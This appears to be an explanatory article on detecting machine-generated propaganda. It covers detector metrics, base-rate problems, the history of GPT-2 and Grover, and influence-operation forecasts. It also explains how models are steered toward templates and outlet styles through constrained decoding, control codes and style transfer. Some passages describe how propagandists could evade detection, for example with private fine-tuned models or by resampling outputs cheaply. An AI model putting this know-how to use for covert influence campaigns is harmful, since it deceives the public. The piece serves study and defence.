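# Detecting machine-generated propaganda as language models improve

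## What does it mean to detect machine-generated propaganda?

Machine-generated propaganda is text that a language model wrote and that someone spreads to influence what people think or do. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Detecting machine-generated propaganda can mean determining that a machine wrote a text, that the text uses propaganda techniques, or that the accounts posting it belong to one operation. Each task has its own methods, and a detector that does well at one may be useless for the others.

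### Propaganda, influence operations and astroturfing

Researchers define propaganda fairly neutrally, although the word has had a bad name for centuries. *A Survey on Computational Propaganda Detection* (Da San Martino, Cresci and colleagues, 2020) cites a 1938 definition from the Institute for Propaganda Analysis, an American research group. It covers any expression of opinion or any action "deliberately designed to influence opinions or actions" of other people towards ends fixed in advance. Because the definition depends on purpose, the content may be true or false, and the aim may be harmful, harmless or even good. For example, a text written for such a purpose is still propaganda if it cites only correct figures and leaves out the inconvenient ones. The survey uses "disinformation" more narrowly, for false information that someone spreads to do harm.

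An influence operation adds concealment to propaganda. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience, whoever runs it and whether or not the message is true. A ministry that puts up posters under its own name is making open propaganda, but if it pays for invented citizens to praise its policy online, it is running an influence operation. Such an operation can succeed without persuading anyone, for example by distracting people from an awkward story.

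Astroturfing means faking the appearance of wide support or opposition. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, stress that the opinion in an astroturfed post need not be false. The posts mislead readers about how many people hold that opinion, so fact-checking the posts does not expose the deception.

### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The library opens at", a model might give "nine" a probability of 40%, "ten" 25% and "noon" 5%, and spread the rest over thousands of other tokens. The program then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

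The probabilities come from training. A developer runs a large body of text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early model with 1.5 billion parameters, solely to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

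The easiest way to steer a model is prompting, which means choosing the text it continues. OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because its output took on the style and content of whatever came before. Newer models also go through post-training, in which the developer trains them to follow instructions and answer in a certain manner. The even, helpful tone that many people associate with chatbots comes largely from this training.

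Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts so that it writes like them. OpenAI gave the example of fine-tuning GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, after which a user could ask for a review with a given star rating and product category. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model, but it requires access to one. A developer that offers its model only through its own interface can monitor what customers do and refuse some uses. The developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't see how people use it.

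### One post, three tasks

Suppose a town has opened a bus lane, and the number 14 bus now reaches the station four minutes sooner. A firm that hopes to build the next lane uses a language model to write 300 differently worded short posts about this, and publishes them through 300 accounts with invented names. One post accurately says, "The 14 gets to the station four minutes faster since the bus lane opened."

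Origin detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a machine wrote a text. Knowing that a machine wrote it does not show that it is propaganda, because an honest person could have asked a chatbot for the same text. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, studied this problem with models that complete or edit a writer's text. People change their style when they try to deceive, but a model's style stays much the same whatever its user intends. Analyzing style could therefore help identify where a text came from, but it failed to separate legitimate uses of a model from uses that introduced false information.

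Propaganda detection is the task of deciding whether a text uses the techniques of propaganda, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Da San Martino and colleagues list 18 of these techniques, including loaded language, appeals to fear, flag-waving and whataboutism (answering a criticism by accusing the critic of hypocrisy). The bus post uses none of them, so a propaganda detector would be right not to flag its wording, even though the firm's purpose makes the post propaganda under the 1938 definition.

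Campaign detection is the task of deciding whether many texts or accounts belong to one coordinated operation. The evidence lies outside any single post: the 300 accounts may have been opened in the same week, or may keep reposting one another. Of the three tasks, this one comes closest to identifying what is wrong in the example, though coordination doesn't prove deceit either. Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2021), in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*, point out that fan groups and activists coordinate honestly. They measured both coordination and propaganda among Twitter users during the 2019 British general election. Using both measures, they could distinguish a tightly coordinated political community that spread propaganda from a grassroots one that was protesting for women's rights.

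### How researchers score a detector

Most origin detectors give each text a score, higher for more machine-like text, and flag the text if the score passes a threshold. A flag on a machine-written text is a true positive (TP) and a flag on a human-written one is a false positive (FP). Unflagged machine texts are false negatives (FN), and unflagged human texts are true negatives (TN). The usual measures follow from these four counts:

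- The true-positive rate, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of machine-written texts that the detector flags. Researchers also call it recall.
- The false-positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags.
- Accuracy is the share of all texts, human and machine, that it classifies correctly.
- Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flags that are right.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which is high only if both are high.

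All of these change with the threshold, but AUROC does not. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) explains it as the probability that a detector ranks a machine text above a human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. But a user who cannot accept any false positives has to set the threshold above 0.7, and the detector then finds only one of the three machine texts.

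This is why AUROC can make a detector look better than it is. *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, warns that a detector can have a fair AUROC while catching almost nothing at a low false-positive rate. Many recent papers therefore report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1%. *AEyeDE* (2026) justifies this choice by the harm of falsely accusing a person of using AI, and treats a high true-positive rate at that level as a requirement for using a detector. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) argues that the right measure depends on the purpose, and finds that false positives remain a major problem even for methods trained to avoid them.

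### Why rare targets produce wrong flags

A false-positive rate of 1% may be far too high for a large platform. Suppose that machines wrote 1% of one million posts, or 10,000, and people wrote the other 990,000. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 9,000 posts by machines and 9,900 by people. Only about 48% of the flagged posts would be machine-written, so a moderator who removed them all would remove more posts by people than by machines.

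The table shows how the result depends on the false-positive rate and the share of machine posts, with the true-positive rate fixed at 90%.

| Machine-written share of one million posts | False-positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9,000 | 99 | 99% |
| 10% | 1% | 90,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 50% | 1% | 450,000 | 5,000 | 99% |

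The last row resembles a common kind of benchmark, with equal numbers of human and machine texts. There, 99% of the detector's flags are correct, but when machine posts are rare, fewer than half of the same detector's flags are. Accuracy does not reveal this problem. In the first row the detector classifies 98.9% of all posts correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99%. F1 reflects the problem better, falling from about 0.94 on the balanced set to 0.62 in the first row.

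### From GPT-2 to the forecasts of 2023

Much of the current concern goes back to 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2 and declined to release the full model. It feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam. The model was not very fluent by today's standards: only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

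In what it called a staged release, OpenAI published a version with 124 million parameters in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, so that others could study each before the next came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes what OpenAI learned in those nine months. Its staff watched public forums and found some talk of misuse, mostly by people with little technical skill, and no clear sign of large-scale misuse. They could not see much of what states or well-funded groups were doing. They also judged that the model still needed a good deal of human oversight to produce convincing "template messages" consistently.

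Detection was hard from the start. In August 2019 OpenAI estimated that a detector would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy in real use, when existing methods reached the low to middle nineties. Its own detector, published that November with the full GPT-2 model, identified about 95% of the model's text. OpenAI considered that too low for the detector to be used alone and recommended combining it with human judgement and metadata, such as when a post was made and from which account.

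A weak detector can still be useful against a network of accounts. In a test reported by Solaiman and colleagues, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing. Grover, a 2019 model that could both write and detect fake news, missed most of the output but almost never flagged human text. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a thousand human posts should produce 0.1 flags on average, so an analyst who sees ten or twenty flags in a thousand posts from one source has grounds for suspicion. This reasoning fails if the people behind the accounts share a writing style that the detector mistakes for a machine's.

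In October 2021, OpenAI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Stanford Internet Observatory held a workshop with 30 experts on how better language models would affect influence operations. Goldstein and colleagues published the resulting forecast in January 2023. They expected cheaper text to draw in more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. They also expected new tactics, such as chatbots that argue with people one at a time, and more credible messages from writers who do not know their targets' language or culture well.

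The cost argument compares writing posts by hand with reviewing a model's output. If a person can write *L_h* posts an hour or review *L_r* posts an hour, and a share *p* of the model's posts is good enough to use, then a propagandist who can run the model for almost nothing saves money whenever *L_r* / *L_h* is greater than 1 / *p*. For example, if one post in five is usable, the model saves money when a person can review more than five posts in the time it takes to write one.

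Goldstein and colleagues concluded that language models would make propaganda campaigns harder to discover. Investigators had often found fake accounts because the operators pasted the same text into many of them, but a language model words each message differently, as in the 300 bus posts. The researchers presented most of this as a possibility and were highly confident only that language models would be useful for influence operations.

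That much has come true. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, reports on covert operations that used ChatGPT. The larger fears have less support so far. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, see no clear evidence yet that fully autonomous groups of AI agents are running influence operations at scale. DiResta (2026), who co-wrote the forecast, says in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is still an open question whether AI-assisted campaigns change public opinion.

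### The detection gap

To find out whether propaganda has become harder to detect, researchers need to test detectors on text like what a propagandist would produce. Dawkins and colleagues object that much research assumes the defender knows which model wrote the text, or even has access to that model. A moderately skilled propagandist would fine-tune a model on posts from the target platform and keep it private. Dawkins and colleagues found that detectors did well under the usual assumptions but far worse when the text came from a private, fine-tuned model.

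The detection gap is the difference between how well detection works in standard tests and how well it works on text made as a propagandist would make it. A fair comparison uses the same measure and the same false-positive rate for both. If a detector caught 90% of the machine texts in a benchmark and 30% of those from a private fine-tuned model, while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts each time, the gap would be 60 percentage points. A modest gap appeared in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues used GPT-2 to recognise its own text with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. After they fine-tuned the writing model on Amazon reviews without changing the detector, accuracy fell to 76%.

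Human text can also differ from the benchmark. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds to give a false-positive rate of 1% on benchmark texts, and measured higher rates on ordinary web pages. The study counts any machine text among those pages as a false positive, so the true rates are somewhat lower. But in the example of one million posts, even an increase in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would raise the number of wrongly flagged posts to 19,800 and lower the share of correct flags from 48% to 31%.

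## How is a language model made to follow a fixed template?

A template is a fixed form for a text, with set parts and slots to fill. In the oldest method, which needs no language model, a person writes "The library will close on [day] at [time]" and a program inserts the values. The result always has the right form, but every copy has the same wording, so copies are easy to find. A language model can keep the form and vary the wording. Some methods make it impossible for the model to break the form, while others, including the now usual method of putting an instruction in the prompt, only make it less likely.

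### Templates learned from examples

Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2018), in *Learning Neural Templates for Text Generation*, trained a model to find templates in existing text. One of their datasets had about 50,000 examples, each pairing a short description of a restaurant with a list of facts about it, such as its name, food and price range. The model divides a description into segments of up to four words and assigns each segment to a hidden state, a numbered category that nobody defines in advance. A template is a sequence of these states. During training the states specialise, so that one mostly produces restaurant names and another produces phrases such as "is a".

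The probability of a description together with its states is a product over the segments. Each segment contributes three factors:

p(state | previous state, facts) × p(length | state) × p(words | state, facts)

The training examples do not show where the segments begin and end, so the training procedure adds up this probability over every possible division of the text and adjusts the parameters to raise the total. After training, the researchers collected the 100 most common sequences of states. For a new restaurant, they could pick one sequence and search for the most probable words that fit it. The model filled the slots by copying names and other values from the list of facts.

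With the same facts, one template produced "Travellers Rest Beefeater is a 3 star restaurant located near Raja Indian Cuisine", and another produced "Near riverside, Travellers Rest Beefeater serves 3 star food". A third put a fact into the wrong slot and described a restaurant "providing riverside food". On BLEU, which scores overlap with human-written descriptions from 0 to 100, the better version of the model reached 59.8, compared with 65.9 for a conventional neural model and 43.8 for a program that substituted new facts into a stored sentence. The control therefore reduced quality somewhat, but it gave many differently built sentences from one set of facts, which the firm with the 300 bus posts wanted. *Low-Resource Response Generation with Template Prior* (2019) applied the same kind of template to replies in conversation, where it could help determine whether a reply was a question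 or carried a particular sentiment.

### Forcing words into a text

A looser requirement is that the text contain certain words. A notice might have to include "book sale" and "Friday", with the model free to write the rest. Methods for meeting this requirement usually build on beam search, in which a program keeps several unfinished texts at once. At each step it extends all of them by one token and keeps the most probable results. Ordinary beam search would often discard the texts that contain the required words, because other texts are more probable.

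Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, solved this by grouping the unfinished texts by how many required tokens they already contain. If the required tokens are "book", "sale" and "Friday", there are four groups, from zero to three. A text competes only with others in its group, so the program doesn't discard one that has just used a required word in favor of more fluent texts that have used none. If "book sale" is a required phrase, a text that has started it with "book" must continue with "sale". The program returns the best text from the group that contains all the required tokens.

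The work grows with the number of required tokens, since each one adds a group. Post and Vilar (2018), in *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation*, avoided this by dividing a single beam of fixed size among the groups. NeuroLogic (2021) extended the idea to logical rules, such as that a text must contain "library" or "libraries" and must not contain "closed". *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* (2026) shows that grid beam search favours some orders of the required words over others, and proposes a fairer version that is nearly as efficient.

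*End-to-End Lexically Constrained Machine Translation for Morphologically Rich Languages* (2021) points out that a phrase the model is forced to include may not agree grammatically with the rest of the sentence, especially in languages where words change form a great deal. The problem is milder in English, where a rule might require "book sale" when the sentence needs "book sales".

### Filling in blanks

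Some templates fix the text on both sides of a slot, as in "The library is ____, so please return your books by Thursday." A language model that writes from left to right would fill the slot without using the text after it. It might write "open late tonight", which would make the sentence nonsensical.

Infilling trains a language model to fill a blank using the text on both sides of it. The developer cuts a stretch out of each training example, leaves a marker in its place and moves the stretch to the end. The model still predicts one token at a time, but it has processed the text on both sides before it reaches the missing stretch. A user can then supply a form with a marked blank and get words that fit the text before and after it. Putting the whole form in a modern chatbot's prompt has much the same effect.

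### Masks and grammars

Infilling leaves the content of a blank open. To restrict it, a program can use constrained decoding, which rules out tokens that would break a stated rule or makes them less likely. The simplest form is masking. Suppose a notice begins "The book sale starts on", and the next token must be Monday, Tuesday or Friday. The model gives these days probabilities of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and spreads the other 0.90 over tokens such as "Saturday" and "the". The program sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the remaining three by their sum, 0.10, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The days keep their relative probabilities, but the next token can no longer fall outside the list, which would otherwise have happened nine times in ten. vLLM's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of an open-source program for running language models, lists a setting that does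 this.

A longer form needs a grammar, a set of rules that defines which sequences are valid. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a method in which a parser program checks the text against the grammar after each token and returns the tokens that may come next. The decoder then excludes all the others. This requires access to the model's probabilities at every step, which OpenAI's service did not provide in 2023, so its customers could not use the method.

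OpenAI then built masking into its API, as *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains. A developer supplies a schema, which lists the output's fields, such as the title, day and place of an event, and the kind of value each may hold. OpenAI's software converts the schema into a grammar and applies a new mask after every token. In the company's tests, a model specially trained to follow schemas matched them 93% of the time, and masking raised this to 100%. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a similar guarantee for its Claude models. *Structural Tag Usage*, a guide to the constrained decoding library XGrammar, shows how to combine fixed strings, free text and lists of choices in sequence, which amounts to a template with slots.

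The guarantee covers only the form of the output. OpenAI warns that the values in the fields can still be wrong, so a notice may give a valid day that is not the day of the sale. According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, the model can still refuse an unsafe request or reach its length limit, and the output may then fail to match the schema.

### How masking distorts a text

Masking checks whether a text can still be completed validly, but not how likely the model would be to complete it that way. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, illustrate the problem with five-digit strings of zeros and ones. The 17 valid strings are 00000 and the 16 that start with 1. Suppose the model gives all 32 possible strings equal probability. A program that generated whole strings and threw away the invalid ones would produce each valid string with probability 1/17.

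Masking, by contrast, makes the string 00000 appear 16 times as often as any other allowed string, even though the model assigns them all the same probability. Both digits are allowed at the first step, so the model picks 0 half the time, and the mask then forces four more zeros. The string 00000 therefore appears with probability 1/2, and each of the other 16 with probability 1/32.

The same thing happens with words. Suppose a template allows a notice to begin with "Sadly" only when one particular sentence follows. A model that gives "Sadly" a high probability as the first word will often begin with it, and the mask will then force that sentence, however improbable it is under the model. *AdapTrack* (2025) states that the ratio of the probabilities of any two valid texts should be the same as in the unconstrained model, a goal that masking does not meet.

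To reach that goal exactly, a program would have to multiply each candidate token's probability by the probability that the text will go on to satisfy the rule. In the example, a first digit of 0 leads to a valid string one time in 16 and a first digit of 1 always does, so the correct odds are 1 to 16. For real text, the calculation would have to cover every possible continuation, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate that second probability from the parser's state, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. Averaged over their grammars, this brought the output four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of distance, and took at most 25% longer.

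### Steering towards an attribute

The same factor makes a looser kind of control possible. No grammar can define a cheerful or formal text, but a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, can estimate how likely a text is to have such an attribute. Bayes' rule combines the estimate with the language model's own probabilities:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) p(a | x)

Here x is a text and a is the attribute. Under the rule, the probability of a text, given that it has the attribute, is proportional to its ordinary probability times the probability that it has the attribute. A program can apply the rule one token at a time.

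Suppose a review begins "The book sale was", and the language model's only candidates for the next word are "fine", with probability 0.6, and "wonderful", with probability 0.4. The classifier scores the two continuations 0.2 and 0.8 for enthusiasm, the wanted attribute. Multiplying each word's probability by its score gives 0.12 and 0.32, and dividing by their sum, 0.44, gives new probabilities of 0.27 for "fine" and 0.73 for "wonderful". "Wonderful" is now the more likely word, but "fine" is still possible, so the method makes enthusiasm more likely without guaranteeing it.

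Three well-known methods obtain the classifier's contribution in different ways. PPLM (2019) calculates which small change to the model's internal activity would raise the classifier's score, and makes that change before the model chooses a token. GeDi (2020) uses a second, smaller language model that can generate text with the attribute or its opposite, and compares how likely each candidate token is in the two cases. FUDGE (2021) follows the formula most closely, using a classifier trained on unfinished texts to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. All three leave the main model's parameters unchanged but need its probabilities or internal activity. A developer can always get these from an open-weight model, but often not from a commercial service.

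### Grover, a model built around the parts of an article

In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) instead had their model, Grover, learn the form of a news article as part of its basic training. They built Grover to test how well a language model could produce propaganda to order, and how well software could recognise the result.

Grover treats an article as five fields: the website domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. Special tokens mark where each field begins and ends. To generate a field, the user supplies any of the others, adds the token that opens the missing field, and lets the model write until it produces the closing token. Given a domain, a date and a headline, Grover can write the body, then generate an author, and then replace the headline with one that fits the body better. CTRL, another model from 2019, used labels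 at the start of a text for a similar purpose.

Teaching a model to generate five fields in any order would require covering 120 orders. Zellers and colleagues avoided this by randomly dividing each training article's fields into two sets and training the model to produce one set after the other. They kept a standard order within each set, which leaves 32 arrangements. They also left out individual fields at random so that the model could work from incomplete information.

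The training data came from 5,000 news sites and filled 120 gigabytes. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, as many as GPT-2, and took two weeks to train. The researchers estimated that the training cost $25,000 and the data $10,000, which they thought real propagandists could afford.

In the human test, three paid online workers rated each article from 1 to 3 on style, sense and trustworthiness. The articles came in four groups of 100: real news, Grover's news, propaganda written by people, and propaganda Grover wrote from the same headlines and other details. Grover's news scored lower than real news, but its propaganda scored higher than the human-written propaganda, with an average trustworthiness of 2.42 against 2.19. Workers judged trustworthiness by whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, so the result is mainly about style and doesn't show that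 anyone believed the claims. The human-written propaganda also came from only five websites known for misinformation or propaganda, which made it easier to outscore than carefully edited propaganda would have been.

Grover was also the best detector of its own writing. Zellers and colleagues trained several detectors on 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested them on 8,000 more. The largest Grover correctly classified 92% of the articles when it had also generated the machine-written half. BERT-Large, a leading model for classifying text at the time, correctly classified 73%, and guessing would give 50%.

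They traced the advantage to two side effects of generation. During training, a language model continues only human text, but when it generates, it continues its own, so small oddities accumulate and the text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. Developers limit this drift by cutting off the least likely tokens at each step and keeping only those that make up, say, the top 96% of the probability, but this also creates a detectable pattern. If each token in a human text has a 96% chance of falling within that range, a text of 100 tokens has less than a 2% chance of staying within it throughout, whereas text generated this way always does. A detector similar to the generator is best at identifying where the cut-off lies.

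The 92% depended on favourable conditions. The detector started from an earlier stage of the same model's training and had thousands of examples of the generator's output. When the researchers gave it only a few articles by the largest Grover, accuracy stayed around 50%. Adding articles by a smaller version of Grover raised it to about 78%. If a detector with 92% accuracy erred equally often on human and machine texts, its false-positive rate would be 8%. Among the one million posts in the earlier example, it would wrongly flag 79,200 written by people and correctly flag 9,200 written by machines.

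### Instructions in a prompt

A user can now ask an ordinary chatbot for an article with a given headline, date and style. Such instructions have largely replaced attribute steering and learned templates like Grover's. They work because post-training makes responses that follow instructions more probable, but it doesn't make any token impossible, so the model can still break any rule in a prompt.

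Current models score near the maximum on IFEval, an older test of simple rules such as word counts and required keywords. Researchers have therefore made harder ones:

- Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *FireBench*, gave 11 models business tasks that required a certain output format, or that required or prohibited certain content.
- Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, come closest to testing a template. They gave 17 models an outline with separate requirements for each section, for example that one section be in German and use the word "tournament" at least three times. In other tasks there was no outline, and the requirements applied to the whole text.
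- Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, first let each of ten models answer freely and noted its habits, such as using bullet points or closing with an offer of further help. They then measured how well it could follow instructions to do the opposite.
- Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, spread instructions over a conversation and checked whether the last response of each of 14 models obeyed all of them.

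| Test | What the score measures | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| FireBench, format | Responses in the required format | 86.9% |
| FireBench, content | Responses with all the required content | 94.5% |
| LIFT, with outline | Requirements met, by weight | 96% |
| LIFT, whole text | Requirements met, by weight | 84% |
| ReFormBench | Sets of three habits corrected wherever required | 50.0% |
| ComplexIF, format | Responses that obey every rule | 48.4% |
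| ComplexIF, tone, audience and the like | Responses that meet every requirement | 76.5% |

The scores are low because the tests require a model to follow several rules at once, and partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. ReFormBench left out the easiest instructions, and some of the format rules in ComplexIF are unusual, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. In ComplexIF, the average model obeyed every format rule in 33.4% of tasks with one rule and 12.5% of tasks with three. Xu and colleagues found that each rule stayed about as hard when others were added, but that more rules meant more chances to break one. Newer models than the ones they tested may do better.

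Propaganda depends less on exact word positions than on message, tone and audience, which models handle much more reliably. In ComplexIF, models met 90.6% of individual requirements of this kind. A propagandist also does not need a commercial service. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, scored 95% on the LIFT tasks with an outline, one point below the best closed model, and had the highest score on the tasks without an outline.

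The habits that ReFormBench measured matter for detection because a habit that persists despite an instruction is a possible clue that a machine wrote the text. Even Kimi K3, the best model in that test, corrected a single habit consistently only 80% of the time. But a producer can discard the texts that fail. A program can check a format rule with very little computation, and if each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, it takes 1 / *p* attempts on average to get a valid text, or about two at 48.4% and eight at 12.5%. Imperfect obedience is therefore a much smaller obstacle to following a template than one would expect from the scores, as long as software can check the result.

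## How is its output made to sound like a particular outlet or community?

A notice can follow its template exactly and still not sound as if it came from a local newspaper or a neighbourhood forum. Style transfer can fix this by rewriting an existing text in another style while keeping its meaning. Domain adaptation instead makes a general model write like a given kind of source, such as one newspaper or platform, from the start.

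### Measuring a change of style

Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, treat style as patterns in word choice and sentence structure, separate from what a sentence means. A newspaper might print "The library will close early on Friday, officials said", while a forum user might write "heads up, library shuts early fri". Even these two differ slightly in meaning, because "officials said" is typical newspaper style but also tells the reader where the information came from. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars consider style and meaning inseparable.

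Researchers usually score style transfer on three measures:

- Style match is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the target style.
- Preserved meaning is how close the output is in meaning to the original, or to a rewrite of it by a person.
- Fluency is the share of outputs that read as grammatical sentences.

A program can easily do well on two of the three criteria (matching the target style, preserving the input's meaning, and fluency) by ignoring the third. A program that answers every input with "Wherefore art thou Romeo?" gets high scores for Shakespearean style and fluency. One that returns its input unchanged gets high scores for meaning and fluency.

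Average scores can hide failed rewrites. Suppose a program copies one sentence unchanged and replaces another with an unrelated sentence in the target style. Its average scores are about 0.5 for style, 0.5 for meaning and 1 for fluency. The geometric mean of these is 0.63, although neither output is a usable rewrite. Krishna and colleagues therefore multiply the three scores for each sentence before averaging across sentences. Both products in the example are zero, so the program scores zero.

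They tried a similar trick on a standard set of formal and informal sentences, with a program that either copied its input or picked a random sentence in the other style:

| System | Style | Meaning | Fluency | Combined after averaging | Combined for each sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies every input | 5.2 | 80.1 | 88.4 | 33.3 | 4.2 |
| Copies or picks at random | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 58.9 | 7.3 |
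| Neural system from 2019 | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 58.7 | 20.0 |
| Rewrites by people | 93.3 | 100 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.8 |

The trick narrowly beat a real system when the scores were averaged across sentences and then combined. Only 3 of the 23 earlier papers that Krishna and colleagues surveyed had combined the scores sentence by sentence.

### Learning a style without paired texts

The ideal training data would be pairs of sentences with the same content in two styles, but few such collections exist. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, used two separate collections instead, such as positive and negative reviews. Their encoder turns a sentence into a list of numbers meant to represent only its content, and their decoder turns those numbers and a style label back into a sentence.

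The decoder is trained to reproduce the original sentence when given the original label, and to produce output that resembles the real sentences in the other collection when given the other label. For the second goal, another network learns to tell rewritten sentences from real ones, while training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make it fail. The comparison is between whole groups of sentences, so no individual rewrite has a correct answer to match.

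Human raters judged that the system changed the sentiment and kept the content of 41.5% of reviews. Li, Jia and colleagues (2018) tested it in *Delete, Retrieve, Generate* with raters who also required good grammar, and it succeeded on only 14% of restaurant and other business reviews. When asked to make a complaint about "slow and lazy service" positive, it produced "we went down and we were a good, friendly food".

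Li and colleagues proposed a simpler method, based on the observation that a few words often carry the sentiment of a sentence:

1. Delete the words that mark the original sentiment. "The chicken was delicious" becomes "The chicken was".
2. Retrieve a sentence with similar content and the wanted sentiment. A negative review of chicken is more likely to contain "bland" than "rude".
3. Generate a new sentence from the remaining words and the retrieved markers, with a neural network that can adjust the grammar.

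To find the markers, the program compares how often a phrase occurs in each collection:

salience = (count in one collection + 1) / (count in the other + 1)

If "delicious" occurs 299 times in positive reviews and 9 times in negative ones, its salience is 300 / 10, or 30. That is above the researchers' threshold of 15 for this set, so the program deletes the word. If "chicken" occurs 199 and 159 times, its salience is 1.25, so the program keeps it. Lowering the threshold deletes more words, which makes the change of sentiment more reliable but loses more of the content.

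The full method succeeded on 29% of the same reviews, while human rewrites succeeded on 75%. A more basic problem is that replacing "delicious" with "bland" reverses the meaning, so it isn't style transfer by the stricter definition. A newspaper's style also depends on sentence length and the order of information, which no list of marker phrases can capture.

### Style transfer as paraphrase

Krishna and colleagues made their own training pairs by removing the style from existing sentences:

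1. A paraphrasing model rewords each sentence in a collection that has the target style. This removes much of the style. A classifier that could identify which of 11 styles a sentence had 88.9% of the time was right only 42.5% of the time after paraphrasing.
2. A second model, a fine-tuned GPT-2, learns to turn each plain version back into the original.
3. To rewrite a new sentence, the program first paraphrases it and then runs the result through the second model.

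The initial paraphrasing matters because the second model has learned to add style only to plain sentences. When the researchers skipped it, the share of outputs in the right style fell from 67.7% to 27.5%. The full method had a combined score of 45.5 on the formal and informal sentences, more than twice that of the 2019 system in the table. Style and meaning still conflicted, as choosing tokens more randomly raised the style score to 76.8 but lowered the meaning score from 72.5 to 62.9.

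The errors could matter to anyone trying to spread a particular claim. In one rewrite, "The machine itself is made of little straws of carbon" became the tweet "Machine made of straw", which is fluent and in the right style but false.

### Control codes

Instead of rewriting finished text, a developer can label the sources during training. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 gigabytes of text, in which every sequence began with a control code naming its source. The codes covered Wikipedia, Amazon reviews and 45 Reddit forums, among others. The model predicts each token from the preceding ones and the code:

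p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | x₁, c) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂, c) × …

Here x is the text, x₁ its first token and c the code. The code affects every factor, so it influences the whole text. Given the opening "My neighbor is", the model continued with "a jerk and I don't know what to do" under the code for a relationships forum, and with "threatening to sue me for not letting him use my pool" under the code for a legal forum.

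For many web pages, the developers used the address as the code. An address often contains the outlet, the date and a few words from the headline, and the model learned how each relates to the text. Given invented addresses containing "star-spotted", it wrote about astronomy for CNN and about the actor Winona Ryder for a celebrity news site. Given "us-president-meets-british-pm", it wrote about George W. Bush, Barack Obama or Donald Trump, depending on the year in the address. It got the style right more reliably than the facts. For September 2007, it described Bush meeting Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

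A programmer got similar results by giving the released model web addresses for articles that didn't exist. One address followed the format of a Hollywood trade paper and announced the return of the cancelled series *Firefly*. The model produced a news story that included invented quotations and put a real television executive at the wrong company. When the programmer replaced "likes" with "despises" in an address about Trump and the video game Fortnite, the story changed to match.

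### Examples in a prompt

Control codes have to be in the training data, but a current model can pick up a style from its prompt, without any change to the model itself. The user includes a few texts from the target outlet or community, describes the content of a new one and asks for it in the same style. According to *ParaGuide* (2023), this approach was already a formidable competitor to specialised style transfer systems. It also needs far less text than the paraphrase method, which requires a large collection for each style.

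The examples don't always override the habits the model acquired in post-training. Given a few forum posts, for instance, it may drop capital letters but still give its arguments the balanced structure of a chatbot's answer.

### Fine-tuning on the target's own writing

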